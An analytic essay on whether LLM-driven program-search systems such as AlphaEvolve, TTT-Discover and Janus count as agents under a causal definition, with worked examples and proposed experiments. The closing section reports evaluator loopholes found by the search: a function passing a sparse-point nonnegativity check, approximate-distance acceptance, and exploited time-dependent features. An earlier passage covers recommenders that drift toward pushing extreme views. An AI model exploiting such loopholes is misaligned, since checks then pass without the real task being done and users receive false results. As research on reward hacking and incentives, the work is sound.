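People do adjust prompts in response to results. Georgiev and colleagues report that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and that insightful advice from an expert almost always led to much better constructions. Bhan and colleagues noticed that some candidates relied too heavily on random search, so they began to discourage it.

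The hint about Nikodym sets changed the prompt but not the evaluator. The smaller sets that followed are therefore good evidence for the arrow from T to C, but not that the model would respond if its programs had different effects, because those effects did not change. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* made a similar comparison on a circle-packing problem. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, a split at least this favourable to the expert prompt would happen one time in five even if the prompt made no difference.

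Kenton and colleagues describe a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers built that model from past data, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions, although the predictions are not a decision. A game graph leaves out this link between reactions and predictions, so someone who reads only the game graph could wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence people's opinions. A game graph of a search with a copied prompt would also leave out the link from the evaluator to the prompt.

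#### Whether the model adapts by reading

Even if the prompt is a copy, the language model's use of it could be a decision. This can be tested by treating the prompt as part of the proposer's rule, so that C̃ covers both the prompt and the model that reads it.

Suppose the model works out which of the four programs from the earlier examples would score highest under the code in its prompt, and writes that one with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Reversing both the evaluator and its copy in the prompt moves the 0.7 from program 3 to program 0, a total variation distance of 0.6. If the code gives every program a score of 0, or every program a score of 3, the model finds no best program and picks at random. The distance between those two cases is 0, so the edge S̃ → C̃ is terminal and the candidates are a decision.

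Now suppose the model only echoes its prompt, so that it tends to write program 3 when the number 3 appears there. It would fail the second condition, because it would write different programs under the two constant evaluators. Constant evaluators therefore help distinguish a model that works out the consequences of its programs from one that reacts to surface features of the text. A real language model may do some of each.

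Results can improve after a change of evaluator even if the model never sees a score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reformulated one of its nine problems, which changed the evaluator and allowed a larger class of solutions. The best bound improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 with all three methods, including independent sampling. Independent sampling never gives the model a score, so the improvement must have come from the larger class of solutions and whatever the prompt said about it.

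A frozen language model that reads new evaluator code and writes different programs is much like a person who adapts after hearing that their actions have new effects. The model's weights have not changed, so it could be described as applying an old rule to a new input, but so could a person who hears one sentence and immediately acts on it. If that person has adapted, it is hard to deny that the model has too. Frozen policies are generally not agents, but this model would then be an exception and would fit Tom Everitt's category of proper agents, which adapt without retraining.

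This kind of adaptation depends on an accurate prompt. If someone swaps the evaluator but leaves the old code in the prompt, the model will keep writing programs for the old evaluator until the scores show that something has changed.

### A model trained on the scores

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system, TTT-Discover, trains the language model during the search. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 programs in eight groups of 64, and all the programs in a group start from the same earlier program. The evaluator scores them, and the system updates the model's weights once. At the end, the system returns the program with the highest score.

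#### How the update works

Let R(a) be the score of program a. The update gives each program a weight

w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / E[e^(βR)],

where E is the average over the programs that the model writes from the same starting point. Training makes programs with a weight above 1 more likely and those with a weight below 1 less likely. A larger β concentrates the training on the best programs. The system also applies a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

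The four-program example shows how the proposer's rule comes to depend on the evaluator. Suppose the model initially gives each program a probability of 0.25, β is 1 and there is no penalty. The model has one adjustable number per program, and each program's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 1.

| Program | Original score | Weight w | Probability after training on the original scores | Probability after training on the reversed scores |
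|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.195 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.206 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 0.360 | 0.195 |

After a single step, the distance between the two trained distributions is 0.20. If every program scores 0, or every one scores 3, all the weights are 1 and training changes nothing. The proposer's rule therefore responds to the evaluator only when programs affect their scores.

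A cruder training method, which reinforces each sampled program in proportion to its raw score, would fail the second condition. If every score were 0, the model would not change, but if every score were 3, the method would reinforce whichever programs happened to be sampled, and the model would drift at random. The distribution of trained models would therefore differ between the two constant evaluators.

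The evaluator influences the weights through the scores, which is a path from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The modeller therefore has to merge the training steps, as with rounds of search. But training stores its results in the weights, so if an engineer erases every stored program and score, a trained model keeps its new proposals, while a frozen model goes back to its original ones. This makes a much stronger case that the language model itself has adapted. That case holds only while training continues, because the policy is frozen afterwards.

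This update optimizes a transformed score rather than the average score, so it can favor a model with more variable scores over one with a higher average. With β at 1, the objective is 2 for a model that always writes program 2 and about 2.36 for a model that writes programs 0 and 3 equally often, although the second model's average score is only 1.5.

#### What training adds

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of their system on a programming competition task that required fast code for an operation on a graphics chip. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Each figure in the table is for the best program from one run, and every run had the same number of attempts.

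| Trains on scores | Reuses earlier programs | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

Training made almost no difference unless the system also reused earlier programs. The training objective mattered too. With reuse, training to raise the average score gave a best time of 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with no training.

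The model's proposals improved over the 50 steps of the full system, while without training both the average and the best scores stagnated. This is direct evidence that the proposer's rule changed. It does not show that the rule depends on the evaluator, because each task had only one evaluator. Comparing different tasks does not show this either, because the problem description goes into the prompt and also determines the reward, so the prompt and the reward change together.

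Some changes of evaluator might also make no visible difference to the resulting programs. Training used running times only from H100 chips, but the resulting programs were also faster than the best human entries on three other types of chip. Timing programs on one of those types instead might have produced much the same code.

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) comes closer to a swap by comparing four ways of turning the same task scores into a training reward. One rewarded any result better than the baseline, another rewarded only new records, and the most successful used a threshold that changed as the search progressed. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result, the averages over three tasks ranged from 0.21 to 1.03. The choice of reward clearly affected the results of training, but all four rewards favoured high scores on the same tasks,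 so the differences may reflect how easy each reward was to learn from. The comparison also covers only final scores, not the proposals themselves.

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes a system that trains the model on rankings of programs, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the training. Another version fine-tunes the model on high-scoring programs and becomes more selective over time. *HarnessTTT* (2026) found that, with the same number of attempts, using rewards to update the proposer's weights gave better results earlier than using them to update its context, which is also possible with a frozen model.

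*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only part of the proposer on the scores, a small model that suggests high-level changes. A larger model turns these suggestions into complete programs. If stored programs count as inputs, the suggestion is the decision, and the program that implements it is a chance node.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

In AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues' system, the language model on each island works in one continuous conversation and can run up to ten test scripts on its current program between submissions. In two of the tasks, its instructions describe how the test cases are generated, but the model cannot see the evaluator or the actual cases.

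One of these tasks was to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The starting rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. In one run, before submitting anything, the model generated 400 sequences of items and measured where this rule wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The model wrote a new rule based on how much space each choice would probably waste, tuned it on its own sequences and submitted it. On the hidden cases, the starting rule used 6.55% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 5.39% more.

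At that point, the model had received only the starting program's score. The improvement came from the task description and the experiments, so a history of scores can't explain it.

Peng and colleagues compared their full system with a version without experiments and with OpenEvolve, an open-source system that follows AlphaEvolve's design. The second task was to schedule jobs on machines. The table shows averages over five runs on the hidden cases, and lower is better throughout.

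| Task | Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing (% above minimum) | DeepSeek | 3.42 | 5.54 | 5.74 |
| Packing (% above minimum) | GLM | 4.46 | 6.30 | 5.54 |
| Packing (% above minimum) | Qwen | 3.70 | 5.98 | 6.13 |
| Scheduling (delay relative to a standard rule) | DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| Scheduling (delay relative to a standard rule) | GLM | 0.847 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
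| Scheduling (delay relative to a standard rule) | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.978 |

The version without experiments did no better overall than OpenEvolve, which requests each program separately, so keeping a conversation going made no clear difference by itself. Adding experiments did make a clear difference, but each run cost several times as much. At equal cost, the full system was still better at packing. On scheduling, it caught up with the version without experiments only after it had cost at least as much as a complete run of that version.

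These comparisons show that experiments lead to better programs for a given number of evaluations. They don't test adaptation directly, because every version faced the same evaluator. A third task, finding equations that fit data, shows more clearly how the model responds to its programs' results. One equation contained a wave whose frequency was hard to fit. With experiments, the model tried many frequencies on the training data, and on two of its three islands the first submission had exactly the right form. Without experiments, the model submitted one trial frequency after another, guided by the returned errors, and succeeded on the 107th submission. Both versions learned how the error depended on the frequency, but only the version without experiments relied on the evaluator to learn it.

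Experiments help a model respond to a new evaluator only if they measure what that evaluator rewards. If an engineer swapped the hidden evaluator but left the task description unchanged, the test scripts would keep measuring the old objective, so the model would have to discover the change from its scores.

This agent's weights are frozen, so everything it learns is in its conversation and the stored programs. When a conversation gets too long, the system asks the model to summarise what failed, what it found out and what to try next, then starts a new conversation from the summary. Because one conversation produces the summary as a prompt for another, the control for copied prompts applies. The system requests the summary whatever effect it has, and the model would presumably report the same findings even if the next conversation ignored them. If so, the summary depends on the evaluator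 but is not a decision.

### Testing the proposer alone

An experiment on the proposer alone has to keep the prompt fixed, change the evaluator and compare what the model writes. A second experiment changes the description of the evaluator in the prompt but keeps the evaluator and the stored scores the same. The table shows what to expect from a model that uses whatever information it receives.

| Proposer | New evaluator, same prompt | Same evaluator, new description |
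|---|---|---|
| Frozen model that sees only programs and scores | Same proposals | No description to change |
| Frozen model that reads the evaluator's code | Same proposals | Different proposals |
| Model that trains on the scores | Different proposals after training | Different proposals if it still follows the prompt |
| Frozen agent that runs experiments | Same proposals until new scores arrive | Different proposals from the start |

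For a frozen model, the first experiment mainly checks the experimental setup, since the evaluator can affect the model only through the prompt. If the proposals differ by more than chance, either information about the evaluator has leaked to the model or the company that runs the model has updated it. The replays in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* provide most of the method. They send saved prompts back to a language model and score the new programs, but they do not change the evaluator.

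For a model that trains during the search, the experiment takes more preparation:

1. Write a neutral description of the problem that doesn't mention what the evaluator rewards. A system like TTT-Discover would need a separate file for the reward.
2. Train copies of the same model with four evaluators: the original, one that favours different programs, and two that give every program the same score, one low and one high.
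3. Start all training attempts from the same fixed set of programs. Otherwise, the scores would affect which programs appear in the prompts.
4. After training, send every copy the same prompts, without any scores, and collect its proposals.
5. Run all the proposals on both the original evaluator and the one that favours different programs.

If the model has adapted, each copy that trained with one of those two evaluators should do better on the evaluator it trained with. The copies that trained with constant scores should not differ from each other.

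In the four-program example, one training step is enough to separate the averages. Scored on the original evaluator, proposals from the model trained on it would average 1.76, and those from the model trained on the reversed scores would average 1.24. With 100 proposals from each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16. But the same random variation in training affects all the proposals from one copy of the model, so the experimenter also needs to train several copies on each evaluator. A run of TTT-Discover costs about $500, so five copies for each of the four evaluators would cost around $10,000.

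## Designers, learned evaluators and evolved programs as decision-makers

Engineers usually write the evaluator and start the search. A system that includes them can respond to changed circumstances by finding different programs through the loop or by having the engineers change the scoring function. Some newer systems adjust their own evaluators, and some returned programs run their own searches. The causal definition applies to all of these cases, but the decision-maker it identifies varies.

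### Engineers who choose the scoring function

In the four-variable model, candidates C receive scores S, the selector uses the scores to return a program P, and J is the final judgment of that program. Suppose J is the money the program saves in use. The mechanism for J, written J̃, changes if memory becomes expensive compared with processor time, or if the engineers start to care about something other than money. Either change gives the engineers a reason to rewrite the evaluator, so the model gains an edge J̃ → S̃, which the frozen loop lacks.

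The best-of-three example shows how much the engineers gain by rewriting it. Suppose J̃ reverses, so that program 0 becomes the best and program 3 the worst. The table gives the average final judgment after the reversal.

| Selector | Engineers keep the old evaluator | Engineers reverse the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the draw with the highest score | 0.56 | 2.44 |
| Returns one of the four programs at random | 1.50 | 1.50 |

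The edge J̃ → S̃ meets the first condition for a terminal edge because J has no children to cut off, so the engineers still respond to a change in J̃. To test the second condition, the experimenter replaces the selector with the lottery in the bottom row. The engineers then get 1.50 whatever they write, so they have no reason to change the evaluator. The edge is therefore terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels S as a decision and J as a utility. C and P are chance nodes because the proposer is frozen and the selection rule is fixed.

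In the two-variable model, the score was the utility. Here it is a decision, because the evaluator's code is the engineers' policy. A computer calculates each score automatically by applying a choice that the engineers made in advance.

Kenton and colleagues give a close parallel in an appendix. A designer draws a blueprint, builders make a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect. The designer would draw a different blueprint if builders followed a different convention for reading blueprints, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. Their algorithms label the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. The building convention matters to the designer only because it affects correctness.

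The selection rule matters to engineers in the same way. Gorantala and colleagues searched for faster code for encrypted data and used the negative of the running time as their score, because their search favours high scores. They could have used the running time itself if the selector had favoured low scores. P̃ therefore influences S̃, but the influence is not terminal, because the engineers would ignore the selection rule if the returned program had no effect on the final judgment.

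There is good evidence that engineers respond to changes in what they want. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a good construction for one problem size, they scored programs on that size. When they wanted a construction that works for every size, they used what they call the *generalizer mode*. For Kakeya and Nikodym sets, for example, the score became the average normalised size of the sets that a program built over many large fields. In some problems of this kind they also changed the prompt, showing AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes, which they found encouraged more general ideas.

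Nobody seems to have tested the second condition on engineers, but few of them would probably improve a file that nothing uses. One exception would be a team that updates its evaluator because colleagues read it as documentation. The team would rewrite the evaluator even if the selector ignored it, so S would not count as a decision made for the sake of J.

#### When the score has two roles

Over many rounds, the loop's proposals also adapt to the evaluator. Merging the rounds gave a terminal edge S̃ → C̃, with the candidates (C) as the decision and the score (S) as the utility. Adding the engineers gives a second terminal edge, J̃ → S̃. Algorithm 2 would then label S as both a utility and a decision, and would assign C, S and J to a single agent. But in Kenton and colleagues' causal games, each variable is exactly one of a decision, a utility or a chance variable.

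Their thermometer example suggests a way out. Add a variable E for the evaluator's code, with an arrow from E to S. S̃ is now only the instruction to run that code on the candidates and report the result. The edges sort themselves as follows:

- J̃ → Ẽ is terminal. The engineers choose the code for its effect on the final judgment.
- S̃ → C̃ is terminal. If the computer reported every score with its sign reversed, the loop would come to propose different programs.
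- Ẽ → C̃ is not terminal. The loop stops responding to the code once the code no longer affects the scores.
- S̃ → Ẽ is not terminal. The engineers would compensate for the reversed signs, but only because the scores affect which program they get.

Algorithm 2 now finds two agents. The engineers choose E to increase J, and the loop chooses C to increase S. This description seems better than either simpler one because it separates what the engineers want from what they set the loop to search for.

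The algorithm detects only that the evaluator's code adapts to the final judgment, so it would give the same result if software, rather than human engineers, rewrote the code.

### Evaluators that change during the search

In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that evolves its evaluators along with its programs. Janus is for tasks where a real test takes too long to run on every candidate. Simulating congestion in a large data-centre network, for instance, can take 11 to 27 hours. A language model therefore writes *proxy evaluators*, programs that estimate how well a candidate would do in the real test. Janus chooses which candidates to test based on these estimates and a preference for uncertain and unusual candidates. Only a candidate with a valid real result can become a parent, and the system returns the one with the best real result.

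The proxies change in several ways:

1. The language model writes new proxies, using a description of the task and the real test, some earlier proxies and a report of their ranking errors.
2. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in each proxy to an archive of real results.
3. It grades each proxy mainly by whether the proxy's top choices match the best programs in the archive.
4. It gives each proxy a credit for each group of similar programs, which rises when the proxy recommends candidates that succeed in the real test.

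The credit is

(1 − α)F + αg, with α = n/(n + κ).

F is the proxy's grade on the archive, n is the number of tested candidates that the proxy helped to promote in the group, and g measures how well those candidates did. The constant κ controls how quickly recent results outweigh the archive. Suppose κ is 5, and a proxy with a grade of 0.9 helps to promote five candidates in one group that all fail, so g is 0. Its credit in that group falls to 0.45, and Janus relies on it less for similar programs.

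On five design tasks, Janus needed on average 59% fewer real tests to reach 99% of the final improvement achieved by a search without proxies. The evolved proxies also ranked candidates better than the original proxies did. The score for how well a proxy picks the top three from 40 later candidates, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for battery charging and from 0.61 to 0.92 for an optical device. Janus fitted the old and new proxies to the same results, so the improvement came from the proxies' structure, not from extra data.

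#### What the proxies respond to

Let P now be the candidate that Janus sends to the real test, and let J be the result. If someone changes the real test, new results enter the archive, Janus refits the proxies, and S̃ changes. This might suggest that the proxies, like the engineers, choose scores for the sake of J.

But the second condition fails. If Janus sent candidates to the real test by lottery, the results would still enter the archive, and Janus would still fit the proxies to them. No proxy would have helped promote a candidate, so n would be 0 and each proxy's credit would equal F, which still depends on the real results. The proxies would therefore still adapt to the real test even though their scores had no effect on its results. So J̃ → S̃ is not terminal, and S is a chance node.

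The conclusion changes if the model includes another variable, W, for how well a proxy's ranking agrees with the real one. The proxies adapt to the way Janus measures agreement, and nothing would cause them to do so if their rankings didn't affect agreement. S is then a decision and W is its utility, much as a critic in reinforcement learning has accurate prediction as its utility. Liu and colleagues changed W̃ when they replaced their measure, which emphasises the best candidates, with one that counts the whole ranking equally. The final improvement on the optical task fell from 656% to 405%, averaged over three runs.

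The proxies' new features also reflect the real test. The evolved battery proxy tracks peak temperature, and the real test rejects any charging method that exceeds 65°C. However, the language model receives a specification of the real test and could have taken the temperature limit from there, which weakens this as evidence of learning. An experimenter could distinguish learning from use of the specification by changing the real test but not the specification.

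Liu and colleagues tried a change of objective on the optical device, which is meant to send two wavelengths of light to different ports. The original score weighted the wavelengths at 0.5 each, and the new one weighted them at 0.8 and 0.2. A frozen proxy, which predicts the light reaching each port separately, scored 0.96 on the ranking measure for the new objective. However, the proxy did not adapt on its own, since the researchers put the new weights into the formula themselves. The result shows that designers can easily redirect a well-designed evaluator.

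#### Votes, opponents and test problems

Other systems change their evaluators for different reasons. In *MEMENTO* (2026), evaluator programs evolve first, using recordings of one starting policy's behavior. Language models vote on which evaluator is best, and the final winner stays fixed while new policies evolve. The evaluator therefore adapts to the votes but can't respond to what the later policies do.

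In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved strategies for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three. A strategy's score is a weighted average of its results against a pool of opponents. Each new champion joins the pool, and the weight of its most difficult opponent doubles. If five opponents each have a weight of 0.2, the most difficult one's weight rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15 each. Their strategies won 62% of games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34% for ShinkaEvolve with the same language model and number of rounds, although their system also used extra computing time for evaluation.

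This evaluator changes in response to the strategies the loop finds, but it follows a fixed rule. The rule would double the weight even if the selector ignored every score, so S is not a decision. Kenton and colleagues warn that a game graph supports reliable conclusions about incentives only if nothing influences the mechanisms of non-decision variables. Here the strategies influence S̃, the mechanism of S, and the game graph would omit that influence.

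*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different arrangement, in which the tests have their own objective. A language model writes both solvers, for tasks such as packing and routing, and generators that produce test problems. The solvers' objective is to minimise the gap between their solution and a reference value, and the generators' objective is to maximise it. The system repeatedly computes the best mixture of existing solvers and the best mixture of existing generators, then searches for a new program on each side that does well against the other side's mixture.

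Suppose there are two of each, with these average gaps:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2% | 10% |
| Solver B | 8% | 4% |

The best mixture for the generators uses each one half the time, which gives a gap of 6% against either solver. If a better version of solver B reduces its gap on generator 1 from 8% to 2%, the best choice is to use only generator 2. The tests change because they would otherwise be too easy. If the choice of generator did not affect the gap, there would be no reason to prefer one, so the choice is a decision with the gap as its utility.

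If the model had only one variable for the gap, Algorithm 2 would wrongly treat the solvers and the generators, which are opponents, as one agent, because terminal edges would run from the gap's mechanism to both. It makes the same mistake with a human and a robot that share a utility. Giving the solvers and the generators their own score variables, which an experimenter can change separately, avoids the problem.

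### Returned programs that run their own search

Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve's *search mode* when they wanted good constructions and did not need to understand how the programs found them. In this mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best construction it finds. One slow request to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions.

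Each new program starts from the best construction found so far and searches for a better one. Programs that search widely may do well at first, while programs that make small refinements may do better later. Because the starting point changes, a program that scored well early might fail to improve anything later, even though the evaluator's code stays the same.

How such a program responds to a new scoring function depends on how it gets its scores. Suppose a construction is a whole number x from 0 to 10 and the original score is x(10 − x), which is highest at x = 5. An engineer replaces this score with x(6 − x), which is highest at x = 3. The table compares three hypothetical programs that all evolved under the original score.

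| Program | Result before the swap | Result after the swap | New score of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every number and calls the scoring function | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Tries every number and uses a copy of the old formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prints 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first program adapts without any further evolution. If every number gets the same score, it returns the same number whether that score is 0 or 3, as long as its tie-breaking doesn't depend on the score. Both conditions for a terminal edge hold, so the construction it returns is a decision and the score is its utility.

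This verdict treats the program's calls to the scoring function as part of how it arrives at its rule, as the merged model does with the stored scores in a search loop. A more detailed graph, with a separate variable for each call, would contain only fixed comparisons and no agent. A program in search mode might also fail the second condition if new constructions had to beat a stored record, as a search loop can because of a minimum score.

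The second program is just as good a search method, but it searches for the wrong thing after the swap. Someone could redirect it by editing its formula, which isn't true of the program that only prints 5. Without such an edit, the two respond to the new evaluator in the same way, and the loop has to evolve a replacement for each.

### Reflexes, ants and proper agents

Tom Everitt's distinction between inherited agency and "proper agents" describes this difference. A spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, while a proper agent can adapt without being remade. In the same discussion under Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Ryan Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle must be for the representation to count. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively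 right answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt said that the ant's behaviour, like the reflex, reflects a decision by evolution. Everitt had further thoughts about proper agents but called them half-developed.

The program with the copied formula is like the reflex. It would contain a different formula if it had evolved under a different evaluator, so its agency comes from the search loop. The program that calls the scoring function is closer to a proper agent. Carey's question about accuracy also has a fairly clear answer in this example. The copied formula represents the score with perfect accuracy until the swap, but accuracy isn't enough, because nothing in the program would correct the formula afterwards.

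Even the program that calls the scoring function is a proper agent only with respect to some changes. A version that spends 80 seconds on a broad search and then 20 seconds refining the best result can adapt to a new scoring function. But if the time limit drops to 60 seconds, it won't reach the refinement until someone rewrites it or the loop evolves a replacement. Humans have similar limits, since a person can change careers but not the reflex that pulls a hand away from a flame. Saying which changes a system can adapt to by itself is therefore more informative than calling it a proper agent without qualification.

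### Whether a selection process can be an agent

Everitt's answer assumes that evolution can make decisions. An opposing view is that evolution optimises but is not an agent, because it is spread over a huge number of organisms and has no clear boundary. A human brain solves problems in one place, so it is much easier to distinguish the person from the environment. Searching also seems to differ from acting. A search ends with a result, which may be very complex, whereas an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes actions that are usually simple.

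The second point is less convincing than the first, because evolution can look like repeated action too. A virus population that becomes resistant to one drug after another keeps returning to a state in which it survives. A search loop also works in repeated steps.

The lack of a boundary is a more serious objection, but it applies less to program search than to natural evolution. A search loop has one database, one evaluator and a definite start and end, and an engineer can list its parts and stop it. The objection is stronger when the system includes the engineers, because their preferences come from employers, customers and colleagues, and it is unclear where to draw the boundary.

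The causal definition requires only variables that someone can measure and change, not a boundary in space. Natural selection can meet both of its conditions. If the seeds on an island become harder, birds with stronger beaks leave more offspring, and beaks become stronger over generations. If beak strength had no effect on survival or reproduction, harder seeds would not change it. People who deny that evolution is an agent can accept all of this, but they also want an agent to be a single, separable thing. That is closer to how most people use the word, but adding the requirement would not change any prediction about how beaks respond to seeds.

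Natural selection differs from a person in a way that matters for these predictions, because it can't respond to a change until that change affects survival or reproduction. A search loop with a frozen proposer has a similar limitation, unless its prompt describes the new evaluator.

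## Whether the loop pursues the score or something in the world

People run program searches to get programs they can use afterwards. For example, AlphaEvolve discovered a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When Google DeepMind (2025) described the rule, it had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. But a search selects programs for their scores, and a score is a different variable from recovered capacity. To find out which of the two a search aims at, an experimenter can change how programs affect one, without changing how they affect the other, and see whether the search returns different programs.

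### Adding the effect in use

Let Z be the returned program's effect in use, such as the capacity it recovers. With Z added to the two-variable model, P has one arrow into its score S and another into Z. The mechanism Z̃ is whatever turns the program's behaviour into that effect, including the mix of jobs arriving at the data centre.

Suppose the evaluator tests each rule on a fixed record of past jobs. If the jobs change so much that rules that used to save capacity now waste it, but nobody updates the record, a new search will return the same kinds of rule as before. In the best-of-three example, reversing Z̃ lowers the average effect but doesn't change the chance of returning each program, which is also what happens when the final judgment alone is reversed. The graph has an edge from S̃ to P̃ and none from Z̃ to P̃, so S is a utility and Z is a chance node.

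Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to distinguish goal-directed from incidental influence. A decision may affect many variables, but a system is trying to influence a variable only if it would adapt when its effect on that variable changed. By this standard, the engineers are trying to recover capacity and the loop isn't, because the engineers would rewrite the evaluator if its rules stopped working.

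In this example, the loop can't respond because no information about the new jobs reaches it. Other evaluators do take in information from the world.

### Evaluators that measure the world

When Gorantala and colleagues searched for faster code for encrypted data, their evaluator timed each candidate on a physical chip. Let L be the running time in the test. The graph is P → L → S, and L̃ is the chip and the compiler, which determine how long a program takes to run.

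Suppose programs 0, 1, 2 and 3 take 4, 3, 2 and 1 milliseconds on the old chip, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds on a new one. If the engineers install the new chip in the test machines, the best-of-three loop switches from mostly returning program 3 to mostly returning program 0, with the scoring code unchanged. This gives an edge L̃ → P̃. If they install it only where people will use the program, the loop still mostly returns program 3, and the average running time in use rises from 1.56 to 3.44 milliseconds.

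The edge L̃ → P̃ is not terminal, because the loop would stop responding to the chip if the evaluator gave every program the same score. Running time is like the mouse's position on the ice, which matters to the mouse only because of the cheese. The loop aims at short running times as a means to high scores. A model that left out S would hide this because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, when a utility is missing, its parents are labelled as utilities instead.

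One change that AlphaEvolve found shows how closely a program can depend on the chip. The original code converted some numbers to 8-bit integers. The numbers already fitted their existing format, so the conversion was unnecessary, and removing it cut the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. On a chip where such conversions took no time, the same change would not have made the program faster.

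Even a physical measurement covers only part of what happens in use. Gorantala and colleagues left compilation time out of the score, so a much slower compiler would not have changed which programs scored best. They also warn that speeding up one operation often fails to speed up the whole computation, because moving data between devices takes time too. Their remedy is to evolve several operations together and score the running time of the whole module, which brings L closer to Z.

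### Scores fitted to data about people

An evaluator can also take in information about the world through data. Kenton and colleagues analyse one such case, a recommender system rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Tom Everitt and others proposed this design in 2021 because they worried that a recommender rewarded for actual clicks might push people towards extreme views, since people with extreme views are easier to predict.

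The example has five variables. H₁ is the user's opinion at the start, and M is the system's model of that opinion. The system sees M and chooses content D. H₂ is the user's opinion after seeing the content, and U is the number of clicks that the system predicts using M. D affects both H₂ and U, but there is no arrow from H₂ to U. Everitt and the others concluded that the system has no incentive to control how the user's opinion changes.

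The mechanisms can tell a different story:

1. The way people react to content, H̃₂, determines which clicks appear in the data.
2. Engineers fit the prediction formula, Ũ, to those data. If people reacted differently, the formula would be different.
3. Training gives the system a policy, D̃, that chooses content with many predicted clicks. If the formula were different, so would the policy be.

Together these steps form the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃. Suppose people who read an extreme article click on six of the next ten items, and people who read a mild one click on four. A model fitted to these data predicts more clicks after extreme articles, so the policy favours them. If extreme articles instead put people off, so that they clicked on only two of the next ten items, a model fitted to the new data would predict more clicks after mild articles, and the policy would favour those.

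Kenton and colleagues say such a system can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to changes in how its recommendations affect them. But the first arrow of the path exists only if the formula comes from data about how people reacted. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different procedure in mind, and they add the mechanisms because the original graph looks the same for both procedures.

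Only the edge Ũ → D̃ is terminal, so the content is the decision and the predicted clicks are the utility. The user's later opinion is a chance node. The policy would stay the same if people's reactions changed but the formula stayed fixed.

#### A search loop with a fitted evaluator

A search might look for code that decides which notifications a phone app sends. Its evaluator predicts how many notifications people will open, using a model fitted to records of past users. H is how people actually respond to the returned program. P has arrows into S and H, and H does not affect that program's score. The influence again runs between mechanisms, along the path H̃ → S̃ → P̃.

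| Source of the scores | When people's reactions change | Does the loop respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Formula written by an engineer | At any time | No |
| Model fitted to past data | Before the engineers collect the data | Yes |
| Model fitted to past data | After the engineers collect the data | Not until someone refits the model |
| Trials with real users during the search | Before the trials | Yes |

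The third row is the easiest to get wrong in an experiment. Someone who changed how people react and ran a new search before the next refit would find no response, and might conclude that the loop had nothing to do with people's reactions. A search run after the refit would show a response.

A fitted model can also be wrong about programs unlike those in its data. If earlier versions of the app never sent more than three notifications a day, the data don't show how users react to 30. The model might extrapolate that more notifications always lead to more opens, and the search could then return a program that sends 30 a day and drives users away. The loop adapts to people's reactions only as far as the model captures them, and otherwise follows the model's predictions.

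### Loopholes in the evaluator

A program that does well on both the score and the engineers' goal doesn't show which one the loop was pursuing. Programs that exploit a mistake in the evaluator are more informative, because they score well without achieving the goal.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from evaluators that checked a condition at only a few points when it had to hold at infinitely many. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is 0 at all eleven test points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

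Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, gives another example in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find polygons in which every corner is equidistant from four others. The first version of the evaluator accepted distances that were approximately equal, so degenerate shapes could score well without solving the problem.

A loophole can also lie in the candidate program's inputs. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for functions that rank the stages of a geometric process, using numerical features of the shape at each stage. In early runs, the inputs included features that depended on how long the process had run, such as a count of the objects created so far, and some candidates exploited them. A rank that decreases as such a count increases will fall over time, whatever happens to the shape.

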